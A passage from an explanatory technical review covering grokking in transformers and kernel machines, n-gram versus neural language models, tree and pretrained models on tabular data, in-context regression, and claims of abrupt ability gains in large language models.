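In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 8 = 5 because the count starts again after 12. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks like this and found that test accuracy often rose sharply long after training accuracy had reached 100%, a pattern they called grokking.

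Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Their clock had 113 positions, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, so the network had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%.

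Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The jump came much later with less weight decay, and it never came without regularisation.

The trained network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. The network does this with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

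cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single frequency separates some wrong answers poorly, but the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Counting them equally gives these scores:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total over all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5 |
| One too high | 0.71 | −2.0 |
| Eight too high | 0.998 | 1.4 |

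To check that the network depended on these waves, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially. Deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise.

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. Barak and colleagues had seen similar plateaus in parity learning and had introduced the term "progress measure" for a quantity that changes gradually while the usual scores stay flat. Nanda and colleagues defined two such measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed, which shows how well the network could do from memory alone.

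| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The trigonometric circuit was therefore in place well before the jump. Nanda and colleagues argue that test loss fell only when weight decay had removed the memorised solution, which needed larger weights than the circuit to fit the training data equally well. Their progress measures are not perfectly smooth, since the restricted loss curve bends where the jump begins.

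In a less famous result from the same experiments, the gap between training and test loss disappeared with enough training pairs, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. This suggests that the sharp drop seen in grokking doesn't require a stage of memorising, although the delay in generalising does.

### A kernel machine that learns features

In a transformer, layers, gradient descent, weight decay and learned features all come together, so the experiment can't show which of them grokking needs. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, isolated the learned features with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM. They used a clock with 61 positions and wrote each input as a list of 122 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks the first number and a 1 that marks the second. The algorithm repeats these steps:

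1. Fit a kernel machine to the training pairs by solving a system of linear equations. The fit is exact, so the training loss is zero.
2. At each training pair, work out how steeply the predictions change with each of the 122 inputs. Multiply these slopes together two at a time, which gives a 122-by-122 grid, and average the grids over all the training pairs.
3. Take the matrix square root of the average, and use it to re-weight the inputs when the kernel measures similarity.
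4. Discard the old fit and start again with the new kernel.

The average in the second step is called the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Suppose there are two inputs, and the predictions have slopes of 2 or −2 in the first and 1 or −1 in the second, with the signs unrelated. The squared slopes average 4 and 1, and the cross-products average to zero. The square roots are 2 and 1, so in the next round a squared difference in the first input counts twice as much as one in the second. When the cross-products don't average to zero, the kernel can give more weight to particular combinations of inputs. All these slopes are with respect to the inputs, and the algorithm never adjusts weights by gradient descent on a loss.

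In the first round, the RFM weights all 122 inputs equally, so it is an ordinary kernel machine with fixed features. Its measure of similarity is not useful for this task. The pair (17, 5) is as far from (17, 6) as from (17, 40), and the training pairs most similar to a new pair share one number with it, so their sums always differ from its sum.

Mallinar and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly moved. Then accuracy jumped to 100% and the loss dropped sharply. The test loss was an average over 61 possible answers, which could have hidden steady improvement on the correct one, so they plotted the error for the correct answer separately. It also stayed flat, then dropped at the same time as the total loss.

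The grid of re-weightings told a different story during those rounds. By the end of training, the blocks that link the first number of one pair with the second number of another had become circulant, meaning that each row repeats the row above, shifted one place to the right:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |

Mallinar and colleagues used two progress measures. Circulant deviation measures how far a block is from this pattern, and AGOP alignment measures how similar the current grid is to the final one. Both improved almost linearly from the beginning, while the test loss stayed flat.

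An entry in a circulant block depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, which makes addition easy. To compare 3 + 7 with 6 + 4, the kernel looks up the entries for the differences 3 − 4 and 6 − 7. Both differences are −1, so it adds the same entry to itself. To compare 3 + 7 with 6 + 5, it looks up the entries for 3 − 5 and 6 − 7. These differences are −2 and −1, so it adds two different entries. The two entries are the same exactly when the sums are equal. One of the kernels in the experiment then squares the total. If the entries are random numbers that average zero, the squared total is on average twice as large for pairs with the same answer as for pairs with different answers.

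The numbers in the block should therefore not matter as long as the pattern is right. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant blocks and trained a standard kernel machine on them, with no feature learning. It did better than the RFM, which had to learn the pattern from the data.

### The match with neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with one hidden layer trained on half of the pairs. When they multiplied the table of first-layer weights by itself, the resulting grid had circulant blocks. The grid's correlation with the network's own AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96, which suggests that the RFM's update resembles what gradient descent does to a network's first layer. They also trained networks on only 17.5% of the pairs. Networks whose inputs had first been transformed by random circulant blocks reached 100% test accuracy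 within several hundred epochs, while those without the transformation had not reached it after 3,000.

On a clock with 61 positions, every number except zero is a power of 2, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. The multiplication grid looked patternless until the researchers sorted its rows and columns by exponent, which revealed the diagonal stripes.

These features also connect the kernel machine to the trigonometric algorithm. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with certain circulant blocks, trained on all the pairs, computes exactly the same function as a version of that algorithm. The blocks in the theorem are chosen by hand, with a separate set for each possible answer, whereas the RFM learns a single grid from part of the data. The theorem therefore does not prove that the RFM learns the algorithm, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse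 as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a 2026 paper, describes it that way.

The agreement is still striking, because both methods could have used simpler solutions. Each number's position on a single circle takes two coordinates, so four combinations of the inputs are enough to solve the task. Neither the RFM nor the network settled on such a compact solution. More recent papers try to explain this by the symmetry of the task, which exists because raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) summarises a result that the RFM's grid encodes such changes. According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), the RFM generalises only if something breaks the symmetry of the data.

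### Sudden by one measure, gradual by another

Since the RFM groks, grokking requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that no general explanation of grokking can rest on the size of a network's weights or on competition between its circuits. Such explanations may still be right about transformers. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the competing-circuits account correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", and the kernel machine result does not undermine that evidence.

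The experiment also limits the mirage argument, which attributes abrupt gains to the scoring rule. Squared error reflects even small improvements, but in this experiment it still stayed flat and then dropped. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score therefore does not always make an abrupt gain appear gradual.

The features did change smoothly, however, so whether the learning counts as sudden depends on whether one measures the predictions or the features. The smooth measures have a serious practical drawback, which is that they depend on knowledge of the solution. AGOP alignment requires the final grid, which is available only after training. Circulant deviation can be computed at any time, but only by someone who already knows that the solution is circulant and, for multiplication, how to sort the rows.

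Whether a jump remains under a continuous score also depends on whether performance is plotted against training time or the amount of data. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs to convergence on different shares of the pairs for a clock with 97 positions. Test accuracy rose steeply at around 25% of the pairs, while test loss improved gradually, and they accept that emergence with more data may be a mirage. For the same algorithm on the same type of task, the jump over training time still appears with a continuous score.

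### Whether the RFM is an earlier statistical model

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes RFMs as integrating feature learning into classical kernel-based models. A statistician in 2001 would have recognised every step of the algorithm. Kernel regression was already decades old, and that year Marian Hristache and colleagues used averaged gradients to find the few combinations of inputs that matter in a regression.

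The combination is recent, though, and its inventors took the idea from neural networks. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues had noticed that a network's weights come to resemble its AGOP during training, and they built the RFM so that kernel machines could learn features too. Because the RFM does not work with features that someone chose in advance, it isn't an earlier statistical model in the sense used here. The ordinary kernel machine used in its first round is an earlier model in that sense, and it scored close to zero.

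On this reading, the important difference on modular arithmetic is between fixed and learned features, and a kernel machine can use either. This fits Wilson's emphasis on learned features. He also remarks that people do not typically treat grokking as distinct to neural networks. The RFM is still not a full substitute for a network. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies it to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

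### Grokking with fixed features

Delayed generalisation also occurs in models that unquestionably predate deep networks. Some of these cases are much less mysterious than the RFM.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model by gradient descent to imitate a fixed linear rule. To obtain an accuracy, they counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a cutoff. Their formula links accuracy directly to the average squared error:

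| Average squared error, as a multiple of the cutoff | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

Late in training the error shrinks by equal factors in roughly equal times, so these rows are about equally spaced. The accuracy shoots up even though the error declines steadily through the cutoff.

The delay arises because test error lags behind training error. With 900 inputs and 1,000 examples, test error is about 380 times training error, according to the late-time formula. Test accuracy is therefore only about 13% when training accuracy reaches 99.8%. With 500 inputs, the ratio is about 12 and the delay is much shorter. Levi and colleagues call the jump in this model an artifact of how they defined accuracy. The mirage argument therefore fits this model well, but not the RFM, whose test loss did stay flat.

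When there are more features than examples, the delay has another cause. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, can fit its training data early, predict badly for an arbitrarily long time and eventually predict well. The weights start at random values, and in directions that the training data do not constrain, only the penalty, acting as weight decay, gradually shrinks them.

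In the simplest version, where the right answer is always zero, the size of the penalty alone determines how fast the test loss falls. The loss decays exponentially, halving about every 3,500 steps at one experimental setting and every 35,000 with a penalty one-tenth as large. Xu and colleagues note that researchers commonly plot grokking with time on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances multiply the number of steps by the same factor. On such a graph, a loss that has fallen by 7% after 350 steps, 50% after 3,500 and 99.9% after 35,000 looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

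*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the effect in Gaussian processes. In one test, three of 40 inputs determined the label by a parity rule and the other 37 were noise. Training adjusted the kernel's overall scale and how quickly similarity fades with distance, as is standard for these models. Accuracy on new examples rose well after training accuracy had. The delayed rise disappeared without the part of the objective that penalises complexity.

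Miller and colleagues' linear regression needed a more contrived setup. It had two training examples and four features, three of them irrelevant, and it started with almost all its weight on the irrelevant ones. The researchers also count gradual improvements as grokking, so their results are better evidence for delay than for suddenness. They propose that grokking can occur wherever a complicated solution that fits the data is easy to reach and a simple one is hard to reach, provided that a penalty slowly pushes the model toward the simple one. In a neural network, the delay appeared to grow exponentially as they added random bits to the input. But a penalty can't be essential in every case, because Levi and colleagues' model groks without one.

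Other solvable models do have a real threshold. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) cites work by Rubin and colleagues that treats grokking as a first-order phase transition, like water boiling. The word "grokking" can therefore refer to a steady decay that looks abrupt on a graph, a cutoff in the scoring rule, or a real jump in the loss. Showing that an old model groks is informative only if we know which of these happened.

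### A small transformer learning to spell

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for sudden changes in a model that writes text, a task far from arithmetic. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five random seeds. Training and validation loss fell smoothly. At regular intervals during training, they had the model write 30,000 characters and sorted the output into words that occur in the training text and strings that do not.

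Several measures of this output shifted between roughly epochs 230 and 250 of 600. The number of different non-words peaked and then fell sharply. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters as "you" replaced "y" and "yo". The correct words also became more evenly spread through the text than they would be by chance.

Each of Hong and Hong's measures begins by classing a whole string as right or wrong, which is a form of exact match. The mirage argument therefore still applies to them, although Hong and Hong argue that it doesn't because the measures are continuous. If the chance of getting each letter right rises steadily from 50% to 80%, the chance of spelling a three-letter word rises from 13% to 51%, and longer words lag further behind. Several such measures would curve upward at about the same time even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model. The rapid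 growth in correct vocabulary also lasted from about step 250 to step 400, a quarter of the run. The experiment shows that behaviour can change visibly while the loss changes smoothly, but it is weak evidence for a sharp transition. A stronger test would have tracked the probability of each correct letter, or something inside the network.

### From small tasks to large models

In most statistical problems, similar inputs have similar outcomes, so a model can fill gaps between its examples by smoothing, and it improves as examples accumulate. Mallinar and colleagues point out that modular addition has no comparable principle for filling in missing sums. A model without the right features has almost no basis for predicting them, so its accuracy is much more likely to jump from near zero to 100% than on a task where a model can partly succeed with partial knowledge.

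Training on a single task with a single solution is also unusual. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more circuits on much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. When Mallinar and colleagues trained one RFM on two arithmetic tasks at once, it learned them at different times, and the test loss dropped twice. With thousands of skills, the drops could blend into a smooth curve, as the quantization model assumes.

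The long delay may be the finding that transfers least to large language models. It depends on training repeatedly on a small dataset, whereas GPT-3 was trained on most of its text about once. Xu and colleagues cite reports of grokking in large language models, but also an argument by Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar that the effect may appear only in very specific situations. Nanda and colleagues saw a sharp drop without a delay when training pairs were plentiful, which is closer to the conditions of pretraining. Other researchers have looked directly for sudden learning of attention patterns in language models.

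Most claims about emergence concern model size, but none of these experiments tested whether an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Nanda and colleagues varied the size of their transformer to check that grokking still occurred, and Xu and colleagues varied the number of features to see how it affected the delay. Mallinar and colleagues could not test the effect of size with the RFM, because a kernel machine corresponds to a network of infinite width. A jump during one training run shows that features can build up unnoticed while the loss stays flat. It does not show that a series of ever larger models, each fully trained, would also jump, and the RFM's test loss changed gradually with more data, which is a reason not to assume that they would.

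Progress measures would be most useful as an early warning, but so far they have not provided one. Nanda and colleagues could follow the circuit as it formed but had no theory of when the jump would come. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the usual method as analysing the finished mechanism and then applying the measure to copies of the model saved earlier in training. The convincing test would be to choose a measure before the jump and use it to predict when the jump will happen, in a model large enough that nobody knows beforehand what its solution will look like.

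## Older models and deep networks compared on the same tasks

Modular addition is an unusually bad task for a kernel machine with fixed features. Older methods are routinely used for predicting the next word, filling in a column of a table and fitting a regression, so comparisons on these tasks are fairer to them. Efron's warning about careless tuning still applies. A network can also outperform an older model because of its design, more data or earlier training on other data, and many comparisons don't separate these causes.

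### Counting strings in trillions of tokens

Researchers trained n-gram models on web-scale text long before transformers existed. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) used up to 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as OpenAI later used for GPT-3. Their models stored up to 300 billion distinct n-grams. Translation systems of that period used a language model to help choose the candidate translation that read most like ordinary text.

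Even with that much text, a model often has to score a string that never appeared in training. The standard remedy, Kneser–Ney smoothing, moves some probability from strings in the training text to strings missing from it. Brants and colleagues proposed Stupid Backoff, a rule that needs less computation. It drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter string and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty. As the training text grew, the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser–Ney. Learned features still improved systems that had large count-based language models. Schwenk and Koehn (2008) used neural language models to re-rank the output of a strong translation system and gained more than 2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

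The 2007 models counted strings of at most five tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed that limit and indexed 5 trillion tokens. A table of every string would be too large to store, so the researchers sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the words that start there. This puts all occurrences of a string next to each other, whatever its length. In "the cat saw the dog", for example, the two positions that begin with "the" end up side by side. Counting a string then only requires finding its first and last places in the sorted list, which takes about 20 milliseconds.

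Liu and colleagues' model, the ∞-gram, finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts which tokens followed it there. They tested it on human-written documents, using 360 billion tokens of training text from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The ∞-gram was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same text. The whole gain therefore came from using more of the prompt.

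Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the match and exceeded 75% when at least 15 tokens of the prompt matched. For just over half of all tokens, the matching passages in the training text had only one continuation, which was correct 75% of the time. These cases account for most of the 47% overall accuracy, so the model was right about a fifth of the time at best on the remaining tokens. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

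Long matches are rare because the number of possible strings multiplies with every token while the training text stays the same size. Suppose that a writer always chooses among 30 equally likely tokens:

| Length of string | Possible strings | Share that occur in 360 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 22 billion | nearly 100% |
| 8 tokens | 656 billion | 42% |
| 9 tokens | 20 trillion | 2% |
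| 10 tokens | 590 trillion | 0.06% |

Under this assumption, making the typical match one token longer takes 30 times as much text. Real text is much less even, but the result was similar, with a median match of six tokens and a mean of about eight. The ∞-gram also treats any two different strings as unrelated. Text about a "cold lake" does not help it continue a sentence about a "chilly lake", but a network can learn similar internal descriptions for the two.

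Liu and colleagues averaged the ∞-gram's probabilities with those of neural language models before measuring perplexity, because the ∞-gram alone sometimes gives the correct token a probability of zero, which makes perplexity infinite. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean probability of the correct token, so lower is better. Adding an ∞-gram built from 1.8 trillion tokens reduced the perplexity of Llama-2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, from 4.65 to 3.95. It reduced the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter version to 4.42, which is lower than that of the larger network alone.

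The comparison is cleanest for GPT-J, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, because it was trained on the same text that supplied the counts. Adding the counts still reduced its perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85, so the network had not learned everything that exact counting can extract from that text. However, the mixture did not help with generating text. In preliminary tests, the ∞-gram sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which disrupted the rest of the text.

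### Examples in a prompt

Liu and colleagues report no test of whether the ∞-gram can follow examples in a prompt, but its definition implies that it generally cannot. Suppose the prompt is "sea = mer, bread = pain, dog =", which should be completed with the French word for dog. Unless this list appears in the training text, the model drops tokens from the front of the prompt until it finds a match for the rest, perhaps only "dog =". It then predicts whatever usually followed "dog =" in the training text. The prediction would be the same if the examples were in German, because the model would have discarded them.

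The exception is a list that appears in the training text with the same ending. More text makes such matches more common, but it never lets the model apply a pattern to a new combination of words. Scale alone therefore gave n-grams no general ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The older models had more text than GPT-3, so the amount of text cannot explain the contrast between them. The relevant difference is that a transformer can use earlier parts of a prompt even when nobody has written the same words in the same order.

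Deep networks predict the next token better than earlier models did, and exact counts can still improve their predictions. Their ability to learn a new task from a prompt makes them different in kind from the n-gram models that researchers scaled up, but not necessarily from every earlier statistical model, because a regression can also learn from a handful of examples if they are supplied as numbers.

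### Trees and networks on tables

For years, the strongest argument against deep learning was its weaker performance on tabular data, such as tables of customers, patients or sensor readings. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux published *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* They worked mainly with datasets of around 10,000 rows, and found that networks performed worse than tree-based models when the data had irrelevant columns or jagged relationships between input and outcome.

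Part of the disagreement in this field came from poor datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Only 12 of the 47 datasets they credit to the 2022 study passed their checks. They tested most models with the default configuration and 200 random ones, and also combined the predictions of several configurations into an ensemble. CatBoost, a tree method, came first with tuning alone, but the best networks trained from scratch matched or beat the trees with ensembles. Design alone therefore gives networks at most a modest advantage on tabular data, and the ranking depends on the testing procedure.

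Pretraining made a larger difference. TabPFN is a transformer that receives an entire training table as its prompt, along with rows that lack outcomes, and predicts those outcomes without changing its weights. To pretrain it, researchers wrote a program that generates tables, each with a different hidden rule linking its columns, and trained the network to predict outcomes it had not been shown. Noah Hollmann and colleagues described the second version in *Nature* in 2025. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an online guide, that version was trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets. On tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it took 2.8 seconds to beat ensembles tuned for four hours.

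TabArena now runs as a live leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated d points above another should have the lower error in a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. These are some of the ratings that Codesota copied from the board in June 2026, with the expected win rates worked out from the formula. Every model except TabPFN-3 had the benefit of tuning and ensembling:

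| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained transformer | 1673 | 80% |
| RealMLP | Network trained from scratch | 1513 | 61% |
| TabM | Network trained from scratch | 1447 | 52% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1433 | – |
| xRFM | Kernel machine with learned features | 1350 | 38% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1171 | 18% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Fixed-feature model | 962 | 6% |

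Most of these ratings are uncertain by plus or minus 30 to 80 points, so TabM and LightGBM are effectively tied. RealMLP and LightGBM are both trained from scratch on each dataset, so RealMLP's 80-point lead reflects their designs and how much each gains from tuning. TabPFN-3 is 160 points ahead of RealMLP. Pretraining is the obvious explanation for that gap, although the two networks also differ in design. xRFM, a scaled-up version of the Recursive Feature Machine that grokked modular arithmetic, does about as well on these tables as XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, rated 1375.

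Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* compared 13 models on 19 datasets in October 2026. None of the four classical models won a dataset, but a win can be narrow. On datasets of more than 10,000 rows that mix numbers and categories, the best pretrained models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 89.2% of the time, compared with 87.6% for LightGBM. Kalelioğlu ran every model with default settings, which favours the pretrained ones. On a dataset about employees' access to Amazon's internal systems, logistic regression beat TabPFN-3 and every boosted-tree model.

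### Where pretrained table models lose their lead

TabArena's tables are small or medium-sized, and its test rows are drawn at random from the same source as the training rows. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) assembled 142 datasets, including harder cases such as predicting for a hospital that is missing from the training data. Pretrained models were clearly best on half of the datasets and matched the best alternative on another fifth. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on those that required predictions for a new hospital, country or other group. After accounting for these two properties, the researchers found no significant effect from changes over time or from a large number of columns.

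This result conflicts with the developers' account of TabPFN-3. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, report that the model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. Purucker and colleagues included TabPFN-3 in their analysis of 22 large datasets and found it far behind the tuned conventional models. The two tests used different datasets, and the second also included tuned networks in the comparison. Several members of the *Beyond IID* team also helped to develop TabPFN-3, so commercial interest does not explain the disagreement. Grinsztajn was also the first author of the 2022 paper on why trees were outperforming deep networks.

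In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) announced a successor with 220 million parameters, about four times as many as its predecessor. Its strongest version had a lower error than RealMLP in 96% of comparisons on TabArena and 79% on the harder collection. But by the company's own measurements, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still did best on large tables and on predictions about new groups and later periods. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the base model matched the best conventional methods for both kinds of prediction.

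Pretraining may mainly supply good assumptions about what tables are like, which would explain why TabPFN's lead shrinks on large tables. In Bayesian statistics, prior assumptions matter less as data accumulate. If so, TabPFN should help most on small samples, such as the 51 training examples in Efron's prostate cancer study. Engineering limits could also explain the pattern, because fitting a million rows into one prompt is difficult.

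TabPFN does the same job as tree-based models and usually does it better. Unusually, the network learned a general procedure for fitting tables. A person using a Gaussian process has to choose the kernel, whereas with TabPFN people write the program that generates the training tables. Human assumptions still enter this way, but they are much less restrictive.

### Regression inside a prompt

It is hard to say exactly what procedure TabPFN has learned, because nobody can calculate the ideal answer for a realistic collection of tables. For linear regression the ideal answer is known. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers sequences of up to 16 example pairs. Each input x was a list of eight random numbers, and each outcome was

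y = w·x + noise,

where the noise had variance 0.25. The eight weights in w stayed the same throughout a sequence, and each choice of w counted as one task. The transformer had to predict every outcome from the pairs before it.

Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell curve and built all the training sequences from them. They varied M up to 2²⁰, about a million. The main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences for every value of M, so the variety of tasks changed while the amount of data stayed fixed. They tested it on the M training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the same bell curve.

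They compared its predictions with those of two estimators. One is the exact Bayesian estimator for the training set, which assumes that w must be one of the M old tasks. If task i has a total squared error of Sᵢ on the examples so far, the estimator gives it a weight proportional to e^(−Sᵢ/2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance, and averages the M tasks using these weights. No other method can achieve a lower expected loss on the old tasks. The other estimator is ridge regression,

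w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y hold the example inputs and outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. It is the best possible method when w could be anything on the bell curve.

A version with one input makes the difference visible. Suppose there are two old tasks, with slopes of −1 and 1, and every example has x = 1 and happens to have no noise:

| True slope | Examples | Exact Bayesian estimate | Ridge estimate |
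|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old task) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (old task) | 4 | 1.000 | 0.94 |
| 2 (new task) | 1 | 1.000 | 1.60 |
| 2 (new task) | 4 | 1.000 | 1.88 |

The Bayesian estimator identifies an old task almost immediately. On the new task it stays at 1 no matter how many examples it receives, because it allows only slopes of −1 and 1. Ridge learns the old task more slowly but approaches the right answer on both tasks.

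When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian estimator, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved gradually toward those of ridge regression. It then learned new tasks much better than the Bayesian estimator did, but had a slightly higher loss on the training tasks, even though training was supposed to minimize that loss.

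### A threshold in the number of tasks

For any fixed amount of training, the shift between the two estimators was smooth. Raventós and colleagues found the threshold by giving the transformer more sequences from each task. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data eventually moved its predictions toward the Bayesian estimator. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved them toward ridge. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. The shift should therefore become steeper as the data per task increases, and the researchers infer a sharp transition in the infinite limit, much like the thresholds in principal component analysis and the binary perceptron.

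The threshold could have been a result of too little training, since a transformer that hadn't yet memorised its tasks might look like ridge for a while. To check, the researchers trained a smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as long. The threshold did not move. With few tasks, the transformer first approached ridge and later turned back toward the Bayesian estimator. This turn came about 39% later with each doubling of the number of tasks, but above 2¹⁰ tasks it did not occur within the training run. The experiment can't rule out a turn after much longer training.

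Another possibility is that the transformer remembered the old tasks imprecisely, which would help with new tasks that lie between them. Raventós and colleagues made the Bayesian estimator similarly imprecise by replacing each old task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They also increased the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32. The threshold only about doubled each time, although the number of old tasks needed to cover all the possibilities would grow exponentially.

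Researchers only partly understand why training favours ridge above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues suspected a built-in preference for simple solutions. Consistent with this, weight decay lowered the threshold, though it also made predictions worse. In 2024 Yue Lu and colleagues derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer with linear attention, so the effect does not depend on the details of a full network. In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues explained the preference for ridge as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A list of memorised tasks grows with each task added, while ridge remains one short rule.

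In this experiment the network matched but did not surpass a known estimator. Its pretraining also has a counterpart in older statistics, the empirical Bayes methods that Herbert Robbins introduced in the 1950s. An analyst using these methods estimates the distribution of the parameters across many related problems, then uses it to solve the next one. Empirical Bayes would lead to almost the same ridge formula if applied to 32,768 of these regressions, but the analyst would have to decide that the problems were linear regressions and that their weights followed a bell curve. The transformer received only sequences of numbers, and when the researchers drew the weights from a different distribution, it learned the best estimator for that one too.

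The experiment also complicates the idea that abilities appear as networks grow. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the number of training tasks it needed before it favoured ridge regression, the method that works on new tasks. With 8,192 training tasks, for example, more training moved the small transformer toward ridge regression but moved the larger one toward the method that works only on tasks seen in training.

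## Abrupt benchmark gains in language models and the choice of metric

Most claims that abilities appear suddenly as networks grow rest on the test scores of large language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues assembled the best-known examples from results that other researchers had published. The results came from families of models, each with one basic design in several sizes. Wei and colleagues plotted each model's test score against its training computation, with computation on a logarithmic scale. In most cases the prompt included a few solved examples. They looked for scores that rose above chance only beyond a certain model size.

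| Test | Model family | Sizes in the family | Size at which the score rose | Training FLOPs | Compute relative to the next smaller size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 8 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA (Google) | 13 | 68 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 4 | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
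| MMLU (exam questions) | Chinchilla | 4 | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 3 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

The gaps in size between the models tested were often very large. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored about 25%, the level of random guessing, with 7 billion parameters and far more with 70 billion. The larger model used 66 times as much computation, and the graph has no points in between, so the score could have risen steadily over the whole range. GPT-3's arithmetic curve is better evidence of an abrupt change, because the 13-billion-parameter model used only about twice as much computation as the next smaller one.

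The best example of a surprising gain was on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's design or its next-token training objective was the cause. Chinchilla failed too. PaLM, which kept the same basic design and objective, stayed near chance at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion.

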